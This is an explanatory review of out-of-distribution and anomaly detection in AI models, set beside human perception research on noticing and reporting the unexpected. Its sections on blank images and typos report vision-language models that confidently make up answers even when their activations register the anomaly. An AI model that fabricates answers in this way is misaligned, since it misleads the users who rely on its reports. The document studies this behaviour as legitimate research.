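# Whether AI models detect and report out-of-distribution inputs as anomalous

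## What is an anomalous input, and what counts as detecting or reporting it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the area of machine learning that deals with inputs unlike those a model learned from. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and gives a typical case: a food classifier that receives a selfie should reject it instead of labeling it as some dish. The field developed around such classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. Language models, which write text, and vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, have no fixed list, and they can answer that an input is odd, which the food classifier cannot. Whether they do so is a separate question from whether the answer depends on anything inside them that responds to the oddity, and evidence on the first is easily mistaken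 for evidence on the second.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The lists it computes along the way are its activations, or hidden states. In a language model, the last layer scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into output probabilities for the next token. It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. A vision-language model (VLM) also has a component that turns patches of an image into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the words. Signs of an anomalous input could therefore appear in the activations, the output probabilities or the finished text. An internal anomaly signal is a quantity in the activations or output probabilities that differs between anomalous and ordinary inputs.

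### Out of which distribution?

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) only relative to a stated reference set, usually the training data. Yang and colleagues represent the reference as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and distinguish two kinds of shift from it. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels stay the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of dogs receives a pencil sketch of one. In a semantic shift, the labels change too, as when the same classifier receives an image of a giraffe. Most engineers want a classifier to handle the sketch and reject the giraffe, so the textbook definition depends partly on a judgement about which inputs the model should handle.

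All this works when someone knows the reference set, but for a large language model hardly anyone outside the developer does. Many classical detectors need statistics of the training data, such as the average activation vector. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) points out that training corpora are often proprietary, and that the open ones are too large to compute these statistics. Modern models are also trained in several stages on different data, with pretraining on raw data followed by fine-tuning on instructions and then further training on people's preferences. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an input can resemble the data from one stage but not another. Its example is a coding instruction in an unusual format,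 which pretraining may cover but instruction tuning may not. The model then fails to follow the instruction, though it has the knowledge.

One response is to change the reference set. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, has learned from so many images that few pictures are unlike its training data. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe how researchers redefined OOD for CLIP so that a picture is OOD when it belongs to none of the categories the user has typed in. If the user types ten breeds of dog, a photo of a cat is OOD, however many cats CLIP saw in training. This definition is usable, but it no longer depends on whether the input is unfamiliar to the model.

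*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to the old idea. It counts a common object as OOD if the object is incidental to the scene or appears in an unusual form, because training gives such objects little attention. To find them at scale, it selects objects that picture-and-caption models match poorly with their names, and people then check the selection. A collection chosen this way will be hard for other models more or less by construction. The paper also reports negligible overlap between its data and the training corpora of open-source VLMs, which is some evidence that the data is OOD for those models but doesn't settle whether it is for closed ones.

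The cleanest solution is to train a model on data one knows completely. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a character-level language model with 25 million parameters on simple machine-written stories that they did not expect to contain typos. Misspelt words are therefore OOD for that model. They also called the same typos OOD when they tested the larger Llama 3.1 8B, which is questionable because the web contains so much misspelt text.

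"Anomalous" is a safer word than "out-of-distribution" for most of the inputs researchers show to large models, because it doesn't imply anything about what the training data contained. It covers inputs that are out-of-distribution, incongruous, nonsensical or corrupted, as well as inputs that lack something the question presupposes.

### Five kinds of anomaly, and four properties

An input from a new category is undamaged but fits none of the model's categories, such as a clear selfie given to a food classifier. A corrupted input is an ordinary one that has been damaged, such as a blurred photo or an exam question with typos.

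An incongruous input is intact but combines familiar things in a way that conflicts with what we know about them. A dog with five legs is the standard example. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), five VLMs counted the legs of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals correctly about 2% of the time.

A nonsensical input has no sensible reading, as in "How many kilograms does Wednesday rhyme with?" An input can also lack something the question assumes, as when the question is "What colour is the car?" and the image is a blank black rectangle. The anomaly here is the pairing of question and image, because a black rectangle is not strange in itself and a scrape of the web may well contain thousands of them.

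These cases differ because several properties that usually travel together can separate:

- Last week's winning lottery numbers are improbable, and there is nothing wrong with them.
- A made-up word repeated fifty times is unfamiliar, in that nobody has written it before, yet by the tenth repetition a language model will predict the next one with ease.
- "Humans use only ten per cent of their brains" is false, and so common in print that it is neither improbable nor unfamiliar.
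- Dalí's melting clocks are incongruous, and anyone who has seen a few art posters knows them well.

Improbability is the easiest of these to measure in a language model, because the model computes a probability for each token. A token's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, so a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Being easy to measure doesn't justify using surprisal as a proxy for the others.

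*CAVE* (Bhagwatkar, Montariol and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for photographs, defining an anomaly as something that breaks an expectation rather than something statistically rare. Its 309 anomalous real-life pictures come from Reddit forums devoted to annoying, confusing or unsafe sights. Annotators rated how surprising each anomaly was from 1 to 5, and the lowest rating is for anomalies people see all the time, which a detector of rare things could miss.

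### Reading a signal and scoring it

The usual instrument for finding a signal in activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations while leaving the model itself alone. In the version that Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, describe, the probe takes an activation vector h from some layer and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The probe learns w and b from labelled examples. If it then labels new examples correctly, the activations carry the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

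A probe will use any feature that separates the labels. Ben-Levi and colleagues wanted to distinguish answers that drew on a picture from answers the model would have given without one. To keep their probe from learning topic words or response length instead, they built pairs with the same image and nearly the same question, in which the model's behaviour differed. A probe for blank images has a simpler version of this problem, because it may have learned to detect darkness.

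A probe gives a score, and somebody has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as "anomalous". If a probe flags 80 of 100 blank pictures and 10 of 100 ordinary ones, its hit rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. A lower threshold might raise those rates to 95% and 40% without any improvement in the underlying scores. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how readily the observer says yes.

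AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly drawn anomalous input gets a higher score than a randomly drawn ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still be useless as an alarm when anomalies are rare. If one picture in a hundred is blank, the first detector above, run on 10,000 pictures, will raise 80 correct flags and 990 false ones. Papers also differ on which class they call positive. Yang and colleagues use it for ordinary inputs, so their "false positives" are anomalies that the detector missed.

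AUROC results also show that the four properties are only loosely related. Liu and colleagues had a small Llama model answer multiple-choice common-sense questions and tried to detect its wrong answers from their perplexity, the exponential of the text's average surprisal. The AUROC was 0.63, so improbable answers were wrong only somewhat more often than probable ones. A measure of how close the activations were to the point where the model would have chosen a different token reached 0.69.

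### One blank image, three steps

When a vision-language model (VLM) is given a black rectangle and asked "What colour is the car?", it may register that the image is blank, that signal may affect its answer, and it may report the blank. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) bases its test of VLMs on a similar sequence, and its measurements illustrate these steps.

Registration means that an internal anomaly signal is present, whether or not the model uses it. Hong and Quan trained linear probes to tell black images from real ones in nine VLMs, and the probe on the best layer reached an accuracy of at least 0.99 in every model. That result is close to the minimum to expect, because black pixels put different numbers into the network than a street scene does, and a probe can find the difference even if nothing downstream depends on it. Their other measure is the increase in the probability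 of sentences like "The image is completely black" when a black image replaces the real one. This is a stricter test because it at least connects the difference to the right words.

The next step is use, or whether the blank affects the model's answer. It has no effect if the model gives "red" the same probability with the black rectangle as with the street scene. Hong and Quan quantify the effect with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. They include this step because testing only whether the model detected the blank and whether it refused to answer would not distinguish a model that ignores the picture from one whose probabilities shift but which still makes up a colour.

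If the car in the real picture was blue, removing the picture removes the evidence for "blue", so the probabilities shift even if nothing in the model marks the picture as missing. A large shift therefore shows that the answer depends on the picture, but not that it depends on the anomaly signal. Showing that would require changing the signal itself and observing the effect on the answer. Hong and Quan explicitly say they do not claim that the answer depends on the signal.

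The last step is reporting, which doesn't always fit a yes-or-no label. The model might state the problem ("The image is blank"), decline to answer without mentioning anything odd ("I cannot determine the colour"), or remark that the picture is very dark and then answer "red". *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) includes a test on scientific figures with blurred elements, in which a judge marks separately whether the response admits the problem and whether it gives a specific answer, because a response can do both.

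A missing report is also ambiguous, because the model may have detected the anomaly without mentioning it. *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?* found newer VLMs more robust than older ones but still inclined to follow instructions so strictly that they make things up. If a model is told to name the colour of a car in one word, it has no room to mention that the image contains no car.

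In practice, a model's activations can contain information about an anomaly that its answers don't reflect. The nine VLMs whose activations separated black from real images almost perfectly made up answers to between 1.1% and 99.4% of the blank-image questions, depending on the model. Something similar happens with damaged photos, where the signal is a matter of degree. In *Lost in Read-out* (2026), a probe on the vision component of Gemma 4 E2B, a small VLM, ranked photos by quality with a correlation of 0.905 to the reference scores, compared with 0.538 for the model's own answers.

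Models also seem to sometimes mention an anomaly without correcting for it. Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words in exam questions, and the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, fell from about 91% to 86%, even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. These figures cover the whole exam, so the additional errors may have been on questions whose typos the model never mentioned.

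### Reports about the input and reports about oneself

"This image is blank" is an input report, a statement that something about the input is unusual. It can be correct without introspection, since a ten-line program that averages pixel values could print the same sentence. "My processing was disturbed" is a self-report, a statement about the model's own internal state or processing, so the pixels alone cannot make it true.

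Grammar doesn't reliably show whether a statement is an input report or a self-report. "I can't make out the picture" has a first-person subject, but it works as an input report if a model writes it whenever the picture is blurred and never otherwise. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) provides a clearer case of self-report. In it, VLMs receive two inputs and have to state which one their answer rests on and what they would have answered from each alone. These claims are about the model, and researchers can check them by withholding one of the inputs and comparing the model's actual answer.

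A model may report correctly on itself without introspecting. If a model is shown a black rectangle and answers "red", it can then state that the colour did not come from the picture, but so could anyone who saw the picture and the answer. Evidence of introspection requires privileged access, which means the report depends on internal information that an observer of the input alone could not use.

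## When do people notice and report the unexpected?

People also fail to report anomalies, and psychologists have long argued over how often this is because they registered nothing. Psychology experiments produced much of the method for distinguishing a failure to register an anomaly from a failure to report it, along with some well-documented errors in making that distinction.

### Playing cards in the wrong colours

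Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, showed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Some were trick cards with colour and suit reversed, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. Each student saw five cards. A card appeared three times for 10 milliseconds, then three times for 30, and so on up to a full second, and after every exposure the student reported everything they saw or thought they saw. The researchers counted a card as recognised when the student named it correctly twice in a row.

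The students needed to see a normal card for 28 milliseconds on average to recognize it, and a trick card for 114 milliseconds. They recognized every normal card by 350 milliseconds, but failed to recognize about one in ten trick cards even when shown them for a full second.

Guessing probably accounts for some of this gap. A student who sees only the shape of a spade and assumes it is black will be right about a normal card and wrong about a trick one, even after seeing the same amount of each. Bruner and Postman admit that they often couldn't tell whether a student who named a normal card correctly had guessed in this way.

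The students' descriptions of the trick cards are more informative than the thresholds. At some point, 27 of the 28 students confidently named an ordinary card when shown a trick one. Bruner and Postman call this response dominance and describe it as a perceptual denial. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row. Half of the students had a compromise response to red spades or clubs, reporting a colour between the real one and the expected one, such as brown, purple or "rusty black". Sixteen experienced what the paper calls disruption, where they could no longer make out the card at all. One of them, looking at a red spade for ten times as long as a normal card requires, said "I'm not even sure now what a spade looks like! My God!" Normal cards never caused disruption. The remaining response was recognition, which sometimes came suddenly and sometimes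 developed gradually over several exposures.

Some students who had not recognized the anomaly began to say that something was wrong with the card, but couldn't say what. Six complained about the way the symbols pointed. On a real card the upper hearts point down and the upper spades point up, so a student who mistakes black hearts for spades will see upside-down spades. "The spades are turned the wrong way, I think," one said. Four of the six later recognized the anomaly and two never did. An input report can thus be correct, and depend on the anomaly, even when the observer has misidentified what they saw.

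Expectation mattered a great deal. A student's first trick card needed more than four times the exposure of one that came after two or three others. Practice with the apparatus can't explain most of this difference, because seeing normal cards first didn't help, though Bruner and Postman's design couldn't completely separate practice from expectation. A study of how often people report anomalies unprompted therefore gets about one good trial per person.

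People say they are less surprised by an odd event if they first have to explain it. In *Surprise! You've Got Some Explaining to Do* (Foster and Keane, 2013), students read short stories with odd endings, such as a swimmer who dries herself off and finds that her skin has turned turquoise, and rated their surprise from 1 to 7. Students who first had to think of an explanation gave an average rating of 4.40, while those who first answered simple comprehension questions gave 5.27. Both groups read the same endings, so the ratings did not depend only on how improbable the endings were.

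### Gorillas, and people who were busy

In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) studied people who were looking for something other than the unexpected item, unlike Bruner and Postman's students, who were looking for the card. They filmed two teams, one in white shirts and one in black, passing basketballs, and asked observers to count one team's passes. Partway through the 75-second tape, a woman with an open umbrella or a woman in a gorilla suit walked through the players for five seconds. Afterwards the experimenters asked observers whether they had noticed anything unusual, then anything other than the players, then anyone else, and finally whether they had seen a gorilla (or a woman with an umbrella) cross the screen.

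Of the 192 observers whose data Simons and Chabris kept, 46% missed the unexpected event, a failure psychologists call inattentional blindness. The rate varied widely between conditions. In half of the tapes, the experimenters had laid separate films over one another, which made the figures partly transparent, and 58% of observers missed the event, compared with 33% when the figures were solid. A harder counting task raised the miss rate from 36% to 55%. When shown the same gorilla tapes, 27% of people told to watch the white team noticed the gorilla, compared with 58% of those told to watch the black team, whose shirts matched the gorilla's fur.

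Experts also miss the unexpected. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) had 24 radiologists search chest scans for lung nodules and put a picture of a gorilla, far bigger than a nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the 24 did not report it, although an eye tracker showed that most of those twenty had looked straight at it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review that found five papers on radiology, includes experiments where the unexpected object was a real medical finding, such as a large breast mass, rather than something radiologists could perhaps safely ignore, like a gorilla. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) reports a similar effect in language and vision models. It also cites a case where eleven of twelve ophthalmologists overlooked signs of iron toxicity when asked whether they could rule out melanoma.

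It isn't clear whether expertise helps. In Drew and colleagues' study, radiologists did slightly better than untrained people, none of whom saw the gorilla. But in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They think the analysts had learned to ignore details that don't help them match prints. Expecting one surprise also doesn't necessarily help people notice others. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a sequel to the film whose viewers watched for a gorilla and missed other changes in the scene.

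Simons and Chabris think it unlikely that the people who missed the gorilla saw it and then forgot. They cite an older experiment in which a woman with an umbrella crossed the court. About a third of viewers reported her when the film ran at least until she had left. Only 7% did when it stopped with her halfway across, so that she was in the last image shown.

These findings all rest on people's answers to questions like "Did you notice anything unusual?" Simons and Chabris were somewhat reassured by how consistent the answers were, since only one observer who failed to report the event at the first question reported it at a later one. But people who have just said no may be reluctant to change their answer. Every observer's tape also included an unexpected event, so we don't know how many people would have claimed to notice one if there had been none.

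### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can be used to estimate how much of a low report rate comes from caution. It assumes that each case, ordinary or anomalous, produces some evidence of an anomaly in the observer, and that noise makes the amount vary from case to case. In the simplest version, the evidence from ordinary cases and the evidence from anomalous cases follow bell curves of the same width, with the anomalous curve centered on a higher value. The observer reports an anomaly whenever the evidence exceeds a criterion.

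Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the curves to the point where the observer starts to say yes. Both follow from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The observer is cautious if c is positive and lax if c is negative.

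Suppose an observer reports 20% of anomalies and raises a false alarm on one ordinary case in 200. Then z(0.20) = −0.842 and z(0.005) = −2.576, so d′ is about 1.73 and c is about 1.71. This sensitivity is quite good, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.89 if the assumptions hold. The observer misses four anomalies in five because it requires so much evidence before reporting one. With the same evidence and a neutral criterion, it would report about 81% of anomalies but would also raise many more false alarms.

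| Observer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.20 | 0.005 | 1.73 | 1.71 |
| Same evidence, neutral criterion | 0.807 | 0.193 | 1.73 | 0 |
| Says yes to one case in five at random | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.84 |

The cautious observer and the random one have the same hit rate, so a test that contains only anomalies cannot distinguish them. The test also needs ordinary cases, and many of them when false alarms are rare. If the cautious observer had raised four false alarms in 200 instead of one, its apparent sensitivity (d′) would have been almost a third lower, at 1.21.

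The value of c also doesn't explain why an observer is cautious. It moves in the same direction whether the observer doubts the evidence or is fairly sure of it but doubts that anyone wants to hear about it.

### Asking people who noticed nothing

Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, applied this theory to inattentional blindness in five online experiments with more than 25,000 participants. In the simplest one, people saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with the cross, near the edge of the display. When asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, 107 of 374 participants said no. The experimenters then told everyone that there had been a red line on the left or the right and asked them to guess which side. Of the 107 who had said no, 63.6%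 picked the correct side, where chance is 50%.

Each person contributes only one trial, because nothing is unexpected after the question. Nartker and colleagues therefore pooled everyone's answers as if they came from one observer, so the result describes the group. A score of 63.6% would result equally if all the deniers had a faint impression of the line or if 27% saw it clearly but said no, while the others guessed. A larger experiment asked people how confident they were. The 204 who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing still located the line at above-chance rates (d′ = 0.34), so the effect doesn't come only from people who were unsure of their answer. Confidence and accuracy were also correlated, a relation that measures of metacognition quantify.

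The residual sensitivity is small in the experiment that most resembles the gorilla film. People counted how often white squares bounced off the edges of a display while an orange or green object crossed it for five seconds. Those who denied noticing the object did no better than chance at saying which side it was on. Their d′ was 0.12 for its colour and 0.23 for its shape, which means about 52% and 55% correct for someone with no bias towards either answer. The samples are large enough to rule out chance for colour and shape, but most of these people had very little information about the object.

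Three of the experiments also included a comparison group who were shown nothing unusual and had to answer the same question. In the one with the orange and green shapes, 71% of people who were shown the shape said yes, as did about 7% of the others. This gives a d′ of 2.01 and a c of 0.45, which means people were cautious about saying yes. Nartker and colleagues suggest that participants may have lacked confidence, feared being asked what the thing was, or worried that saying yes would look like admitting they hadn't been concentrating on their task. Under the same signal detection model, a neutral criterion would have raised the hit rate from 71% to about 84%, so caution explains a bit less than half of the misses in that experiment.

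Nartker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who deny noticing the object are often dimly aware of it. Their correct guesses could instead draw on information that never became conscious. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but they make it hard to argue that people who answer "no" took in nothing about the object.

### Sensing a change without seeing it

People can also make the opposite mistake and report an anomaly on very thin evidence. In *Visual Sensing Without Seeing*, Rensink (2004) described what he took to be a new form of awareness, and the dispute that followed was about this kind of mistake. He showed 40 people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, separated by brief grey screens that make even large changes hard to find. Participants pressed a key when they felt that something was changing, and again when they could see what it was.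 He told them that every trial would contain a change, but six of the 48 did not.

Rensink counted a trial as sensing if at least a second passed between the two key presses. Nineteen people almost never had such a gap. Another nine had such gaps but also responded on at least half of the trials without a change, so he set them aside as guessers. The other twelve, about 30%, seemed able to sense a change before they saw it. They did so on 82 of 504 trials with a change, and the gap averaged 2.35 seconds. Their false-alarm rate was 16.7%, and he estimated their d′ at 2.1 or more.

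Rensink argued from the timing that sensing is not just seeing with a lower criterion, where faint evidence triggers the first key press and more of the same evidence triggers the second. If sensing needed less evidence, it should come early. But for two of the three kinds of change, the first key press on sensing trials came later on average than seeing did on the other trials. After sensing one of these changes, people took about as long to find it as if they had started from scratch.

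Simons, Nevarez and Boot (2005) replied in *Visual sensing is seeing* that some people detect a change and then take time to verify it before committing themselves. In Rensink's sequence the picture switched every 0.64 seconds, so a gap of 2.35 seconds allows three or four switches, which seems about right for checking. Simons and colleagues also repeated the experiment with more trials, including trials without a change. According to *Mindsight Reconsidered* (2006), a blog summary of their paper, people who reported more sensing also raised more false alarms, as expected if the "sensers" were simply more willing to press the first key.

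The reply seems to me the better supported of the two on how to classify people, because Rensink had only six no-change trials per person, so a single false alarm moves someone's rate by 17 percentage points. It doesn't follow that nobody can detect a change without identifying it.

 

*Detecting Unidentified Changes*, a later paper, argues that people can detect a change without identifying it, probably by picking up a shift in the scene's overall statistics. *Sensing and seeing associated with overlapping occipitoparietal activation in simultaneous EEG-fMRI* offers some support from brain scans. Visual and parietal areas were more active when people detected a colour change they couldn't locate than when they missed the change. That difference could still reflect stronger evidence on the trials where people reported a change, rather than a separate mode of awareness.

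### Brain responses without a report

Electrodes on the scalp pick up several brain responses to errors and irregularities. One is the N400, which is larger when a word fits its context badly. Some of these responses occur whether or not the person notices anything, while others occur mostly when the person does notice.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2001), in *Error-related brain potentials are differentially related to awareness of response errors*, asked people to look away from a mark that suddenly appeared to one side. People's eyes tend to jump towards such a mark, often too briefly for them to notice. Participants pressed a button whenever they thought they had looked towards the mark by mistake. The error-related negativity, a dip in voltage within about a tenth of a second of a mistake, was as large for the mistakes they missed as for the ones they noticed. The error positivity, a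 slower rise that follows it, was much larger for the ones they noticed. However, Wessel (2012) reviewed a decade of such work in *Error awareness and the error-related negativity* and found that the error-related negativity was also larger for noticed errors in a number of experiments.

Bekinschtein and colleagues (2009), in *Neural signature of the conscious processing of auditory regularities*, separated two kinds of irregularity in sound. They played series of five tones, and in some blocks most series consisted of four identical tones followed by a different one. The fifth tone broke the pattern within the series, but listeners soon came to expect it, so a rare series of five identical tones became the unexpected event. The mismatch negativity, an early response in the auditory cortex, followed the odd fifth tone even when listeners were busy with a visual task. The P3b, a later response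 across much of the brain, followed the rare series only when listeners were attentive and aware of the violation. In effect, the early response depends on how a sound differs from the last second of sound, and the later response on how it differs from the last few minutes.

The P3b may depend more on the task than on awareness. In *Gamma band activity and the P3 reflect post-perceptual processes, not visual awareness*, Pitts and colleagues (2014) found no P3b for shapes that people had seen but did not need for the task.

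Brain recordings depend on the criterion too, because researchers sort the trials into noticed and unnoticed by what the participant said or pressed. Nartker and colleagues make this point about inattentional blindness. Unexpected line patterns produce the same early brain response in people who report them and people who don't, which some researchers take as evidence of unconscious processing. But if many of the people who say no are faintly aware of the pattern, the recording isn't evidence of that. It does show that the brain registered the pattern, though such registration has limits. In another experiment that Nartker and colleagues cite, the brains of people who missed written words responded no differently to words than to meaningless strings of letters.

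### Explaining one's own behaviour

People are considerably worse at explaining why they did something than at the simpler self-report of whether they noticed something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a stall where shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it. Psychologists call such sincere but invented explanations confabulation.

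Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their own behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as they would for a stranger. Their best evidence comes from comparing people's explanations of their own judgements with outsiders' guesses. In one experiment, people judged a job applicant from a file whose details varied, then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who only guessed how such details would influence a judge, gave nearly the same answers, and for most of the judgements neither group's answers matched the real effects. Making the judgements themselves apparently didn't help the judges explain them, so in this report's terms their explanations showed no privileged access.

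*Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) became the main reply. It argues that people can report accurately on what is in their attention during a task or just afterwards. Their reports go wrong when the question concerns something they never attended to, comes too late, or asks what caused their behavior rather than what they were thinking. A shopper can say "I'm looking at the third pair now" without knowing what influences the choice. But introspection can't tell the shopper whether a pair's position affected that choice, because the effect shows up only in averages over many shoppers.

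The stockings may even be a poor example of confabulation. Newell and Shanks (2014) point out in *Unconscious influences on decision making* that people tend to inspect such a row from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the best so far and switches when the new one seems no worse, the shopper will choose the last pair most often without position playing any part in their reasoning. On that account, the shoppers were right to deny that position influenced their choice, and the experimenters had asked about the wrong cause.

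## How well do outputs and activations separate anomalous inputs from ordinary ones?

Researchers can read every activation in a neural network, whereas psychologists have to infer what a person registered from guesses, key presses and scalp voltages. But researchers must still decide what to compute from those activations. Between 2016 and 2020, work on image classifiers produced three scores that later papers still use as standard comparisons.

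### Three scores for a classifier

A classifier's last layer gives each category a number called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed using the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability, as the score. An input counts as OOD if its score falls below a threshold. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and notes that their baseline was still hard to beat.

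The probability is a poor measure of confidence at face value. When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, it classified the noise as a digit with an average probability of 91%. This is partly because the exponentials turn modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. But real digits usually received even higher probabilities, so the probability still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 reached 0.95 against pictures of scenes. (CIFAR-10, which is used throughout this literature, contains small colour photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks.) The probability worked less well on subtle shifts in text. For a network trained to label parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, the AUROC was 0.80 for tweets and only 0.61 for weblogs, which are closer in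 style to a newspaper.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, widened the gap by processing both the image and the softmax output. With the threshold set so that 95% of ordinary images passed, their method let through 4.3% of OOD images, down from 34.7%. Most later papers report results at this threshold, where the false-alarm rate is 5% and the miss rate is the share of OOD images that pass. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, object that the method's settings were tuned on OOD examples, which are often unavailable in advance.

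The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, uses the logits before the softmax function rescales them. In its simplest form it is

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

and a higher energy means the input is more likely to be OOD. Three sets of logits show how it differs from the softmax score:

| Logits | Top probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|
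| (8, 1, 0) | 0.999 | −8.0 |
| (2, 1, 0) | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| (5, −2, −2) | 0.998 | −5.0 |

If ordinary inputs usually produce logits like those in the first row, both scores would flag (2, 1, 0). The softmax score would not flag (5, −2, −2), because the top probability is almost the same as in the first row, but the energy is 3 units higher.

The softmax score misses this because it depends only on the differences between logits. The score's logarithm equals the energy plus the largest logit, and for (5, −2, −2) the two nearly cancel, leaving −0.002. In an example with real images from Liu, Owens and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a photo of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

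They also argue that training lowers the energy of training inputs, so that energy is aligned with how probable an input is under the training data. This alignment isn't guaranteed, because the usual training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and adding the same number to all the logits for an input changes its energy without changing the loss. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether energy follows unfamiliarity in practice. On six OOD datasets, using energy instead of the softmax score cut the average miss rate of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets, so the improvement was mostly around the chosen threshold.

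Lee and colleagues had already tried going further back into the network. They thought that the output layer fits the labels too closely, and that activations would retain more information about what makes an input abnormal. Their method runs the training images through the network and records the activation vector h for each, typically from the layer before the last. It then computes the mean vector μ_c for each category c, and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely activations spread around their category's mean in each direction. The score of a new input is

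M(x) = max_c [ −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) ]

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest category. Unlike ordinary distance, it allows for spread. If training activations have a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, then moving 5 units from the mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first case and 25 in the second.

When a CIFAR-10 classifier was given the house-number photos from the SVHN dataset, the softmax score detected 32% of them as OOD at the usual threshold. The distance score detected 55%, and the method of Liang, Li and Srikant detected 87%. Lee and colleagues raised the distance score's rate to 96% by altering each image slightly to improve its score and combining the scores from all layers, using weights set by a small classifier trained on validation examples. Early layers often separated the images better than the last layer.

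### When the wrong images are more probable

All three scores rely on a network that learned to tell categories apart. A generative model instead learns what the training images are like. It assigns every possible image x a probability density p(x), also called the image's likelihood, and training raises the density of the training images. A low density would therefore seem to indicate an OOD image.

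*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that likelihood doesn't reliably separate anomalous inputs from ordinary ones. Models trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists results for a diffusion model, a newer kind of generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Its AUROC on the same two datasets is 0.091, which means that when one image is drawn at random from each, the model rates the house number as more probable about 91% of the time. When house numbers are the ordinary images instead, the AUROC is 0.990. Flipping the sign of the score would therefore raise the first AUROC to 0.909 but lower the second to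 0.010.

One possible explanation, which Nalisnick and colleagues suspected, is that their models captured low-level statistics more than the content of images. They also found that poor training was not the cause. They studied Glow, which converts an image into a code through reversible steps, and showed that if those steps stretch all regions of image space equally, the problem persists whatever the model's parameters.

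Newer models seem to have the same problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. It detected out-of-distribution photos of plants and animals fairly well but failed badly on close-up textures. The model often reconstructed the textures accurately from noisy versions, even though it had never trained on them.

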